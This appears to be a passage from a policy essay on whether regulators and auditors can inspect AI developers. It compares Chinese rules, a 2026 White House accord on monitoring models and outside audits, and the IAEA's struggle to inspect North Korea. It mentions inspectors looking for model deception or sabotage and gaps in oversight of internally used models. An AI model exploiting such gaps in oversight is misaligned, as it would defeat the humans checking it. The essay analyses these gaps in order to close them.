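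China's rules give officials more power. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to cooperate with government inspections. If officials ask, a company must explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and provide technical help. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment, and the company must register its algorithms. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend its service.

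Much of the Chinese assessment concerns what a chatbot tells the public, including whether it produces political content that the state forbids. The right to demand explanations of an algorithm could help an inspector look for deception or sabotage, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does. The rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. Both the European and the Chinese rules are therefore weakest for models that a company uses only internally.

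### The White House Accord

In the United States, the federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the National Law Review examined in detail. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors on each company's board to oversee the results.

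The agreement follows a pattern that banks and other regulated firms have used for years, and it could help. An outside auditor who reports to independent directors can go to them when managers ignore a problem. But the page does not state who counts as independent, what an auditor may see or how the auditor should test the controls. The companies do not have to publish the audits, and no agency supervises them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

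In December the White House announced that the companies are to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee that will judge compliance is due to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they are less useful for exposing one that hires an auditor on December 30 and gives it two days with selected documents, because that company would also have met the deadline.

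The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who is in charge of carrying out the accord, may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. American stockbrokers already have such a body, FINRA, which can demand documents and testimony from its members and expel those that refuse. This works because federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA and a government agency supervises it. An AI industry body would have little more power over developers than METR has if they could leave it and carry on as before.

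### North Korea, 1992–1994

A legal duty makes refusing access a violation, but someone still has to act on the violation. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, all of it in 1990. This was far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

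IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant where North Korea had done the work, at Yongbyon. One type of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium. Separating plutonium from used fuel also removes the americium, which in effect starts a clock. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so after t years:

americium ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

This gives a ratio of about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium at one time, the samples should all have been about the same age. Instead, they pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The radioactive waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. The inspectors could tell that the declaration was wrong, but not whether North Korea was hiding a few more grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb.

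Two sites nearby seemed likely to hold waste that would settle the question. American satellite pictures suggested that North Korea had tried to disguise them. North Korea said they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear work, and would not let inspectors take samples there. On February 9, 1993, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, formally demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

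On April 1 the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The agency had followed its rules, and within two months of the refusal, governments had a formal finding to act on. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to let the inspectors do their work, but imposed no penalty. China, which could veto any sanctions, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and from then on let inspectors do only part of their work.

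Inspectors then lost evidence because of the delay. In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors record where each had been, which would have helped the IAEA work out how much plutonium the reactor had made in earlier years. That October the United States offered oil and two new reactors in return for a freeze on the programme. North Korea did not have to resolve the discrepancy until much of the first new reactor was complete, and builders never got that far. The deal collapsed in 2002 without the special inspection having taken place, and none took place after North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

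The deal froze plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, with inspectors present, so enforcement did not fail completely. But the inspectors' right of access depended on other governments' willingness to enforce it, which in 1993 and 1994 could have meant going to war.

AI developers would be easier to punish than North Korea was. They have customers and bank accounts within reach of the courts, and the EU can fine them without risking military retaliation. But a company can respond in some of the same ways, by withdrawing a model from the European market, as North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, or by destroying evidence during the legal dispute. It may also have the support of a powerful government. Bloomberg noted that the planned investigations could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target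 American firms.

### Whether government evaluators are independent

A legal right of access usually puts a government in charge of examinations, and that government may also want a particular result. In November 2026, officials at CAISSI, the American centre for testing AI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared the administration might change or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

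The centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job in April within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees some value in a capable government tester.

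Reporting to the White House doesn't prove that anyone has altered a result, and AP's account gives no example of it. But outsiders could not tell if someone had, because the centre no longer publishes assessments that they could compare with other evidence. METR also depends on people who may dislike its findings, though readers can see its reports and its own list of the compromises it made.

The centre's purposes can also conflict. When the Commerce Department reorganised it in June 2025, the department told it to assess AI systems, serve as the industry's main point of contact in government, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (quoted in Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*). An office with that last task could find a dangerous flaw in an American model and be reluctant to publish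 the finding because European regulators might use it.

The European Commission has a similar but less direct conflict. It enforces the AI Act, but it also negotiates trade with the United States and wants Europe to attract AI companies. Its rules on independent experts address the experts' ties to developers but do not protect the experts from political pressure within the Commission. A developer can ask the Court of Justice to overturn a fine, but if the Commission decides for diplomatic reasons not to investigate, there is no fine for the court to review.
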